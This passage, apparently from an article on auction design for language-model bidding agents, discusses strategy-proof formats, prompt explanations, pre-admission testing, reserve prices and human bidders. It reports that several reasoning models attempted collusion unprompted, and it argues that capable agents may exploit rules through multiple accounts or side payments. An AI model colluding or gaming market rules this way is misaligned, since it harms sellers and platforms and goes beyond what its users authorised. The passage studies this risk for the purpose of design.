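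Obviously strategy-proof formats help weaker agents further, but they aren't always available. No such version of deferred acceptance exists for arbitrary school priorities. The version Zhu and colleagues tested works only if the priorities contain no cycle of a certain kind, so they used markets where two students outranked the other two at every school. Real priorities often depend on where families live and may contain such cycles. The second matching example above contains one, because school a prefers student 2 to student 1 and student 1 to student 3, while school b prefers student 3 to student 2.

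Clock auctions are also slow. With 50-cent steps, an agent with a value of $30 has to make about 60 decisions, each of which may require a separate call to the model. Allowing agents to submit an exit price in advance would reduce the number of calls and would suit models like GPT-5-mini, which stated the right strategy but never completed the steps. But the auction would then be close to a sealed-bid one again.

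Explaining why it is safe to report truthfully takes almost no effort, and a direct statement seems to work better than an invitation to reason. One of Zhu and colleagues' prompts told bidders that everyone knew the rules and that rational bidders would converge. The average error fell from $3.16 to $2.13, though the result didn't hold up in a stricter test that counted the four models as only four observations. Asking what rivals would do made bids worse.

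Agents may believe whatever they are told, and a dishonest platform could exploit this by describing a first-price auction as one where a bid never affects the price. Zhu and colleagues have tested false safety statements on newer models but have not released the results. Those results would show whether an explanation helps agents understand the rules or only tells them what to do.

Testing each model before admitting it is more reliable than trusting its reputation. If a model makes no serious errors in 300 independent trials, a platform can be about 95% confident that the model makes them less than 1% of the time, at least for the wording and situations in the test. The platform would need to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model or the platform changed its text.

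However, excluding models that fail can be worse than tolerating them. Suppose the platform in the example bars the one shader and leaves two truthful bidders. The average price drops from $23.42 to $16.33, and the winner's average value drops from $36.59 to $32.67. The platform would be giving up almost $4 of value per auction to avoid errors that reduce it by 16 cents. Trivedi and colleagues also propose filtering out weak agents, but they target agents whose answers are worth little, not ones that bid badly for something they value. For an agent that misbids, the platform would do better to ask for its value and calculate the bid itself.

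None of these measures stops collusion, which several reasoning models attempted without any suggestion from the experimenters. A reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item, limits the seller's loss. If all three bidders in the example collude perfectly, they pay nothing without a reserve. With a reserve of $24.50, they pay that amount whenever one or more of them values the item that highly, which happens seven times in eight, so the seller still averages $21.44. However, the reserve also leaves the item unsold one time in eight, even if everyone is honest.

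Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a platform could enter its own model as a bidder, much as shops sell their own brands beside other companies' products. The model's bid would act like a reserve price. Unlike a shill bidder, the model would answer the prompt if it won, but competing agents would still have reason to ask whether the platform looks at their bids before placing its own.

### How far to rely on rationality

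The strongest argument for designing around rational agents is that the particular mistakes one would otherwise design around change with every new model. Suppose a seller notices the 12% shading and divides every bid by 0.88 before running the auction. This works as long as everyone shades. Then one user switches to an accurate model, which bids $30 for an item worth $30 to her. The seller counts this bid as $34.09, so the user beats a shader who values the item at $33 and pays $33, losing $3. She would do better if her agent also shaded by 12%, so the correction has made truthful bidding a mistake.

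Designers do not need to adjust a strategy-proof rule as models improve, because better agents make fewer errors under it. They can also test an artificial agent thousands of times before it bids on anyone's behalf, which they could not do with a person.

The strongest argument against designing rules for near-rational agents is that an agent that can work out why honesty is best for a bidder with one account may also work out what it could gain by using two, or by paying a rival to stay away. A designer who assumes near-perfect reasoning when predicting honest bids should also assume it when looking for gaps in the rules. Those gaps may be manageable in an auction of a single item with a reserve price, but near-perfect reasoning is a reason to expect trouble in a multi-item auction where anyone can open an account.

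Artificial agents also tend to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas people misread rules in different ways and many of their errors offset one another. If all three bidders use Sonnet 5 and read the menu description, the seller loses a third of the revenue. The right bidder still wins, so a platform that checked only the allocation would miss the loss.

Many markets will also include people for some time, and people may struggle with a rule that suits accurate agents. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was nearly useless for predicting which private-value auction formats people find difficult, because it made almost no errors in any of them. GPT-4o made larger errors but ranked the formats much as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.60. In a simulated eBay-style marketplace, language models also reproduced people's habit of bidding late. When the auction had a fixed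 end, they placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period, compared with 7% when late bids extended the auction. A designer who tested rules only on the most rational agents would miss such problems, and might drop a clock or an explanation that human bidders still need.
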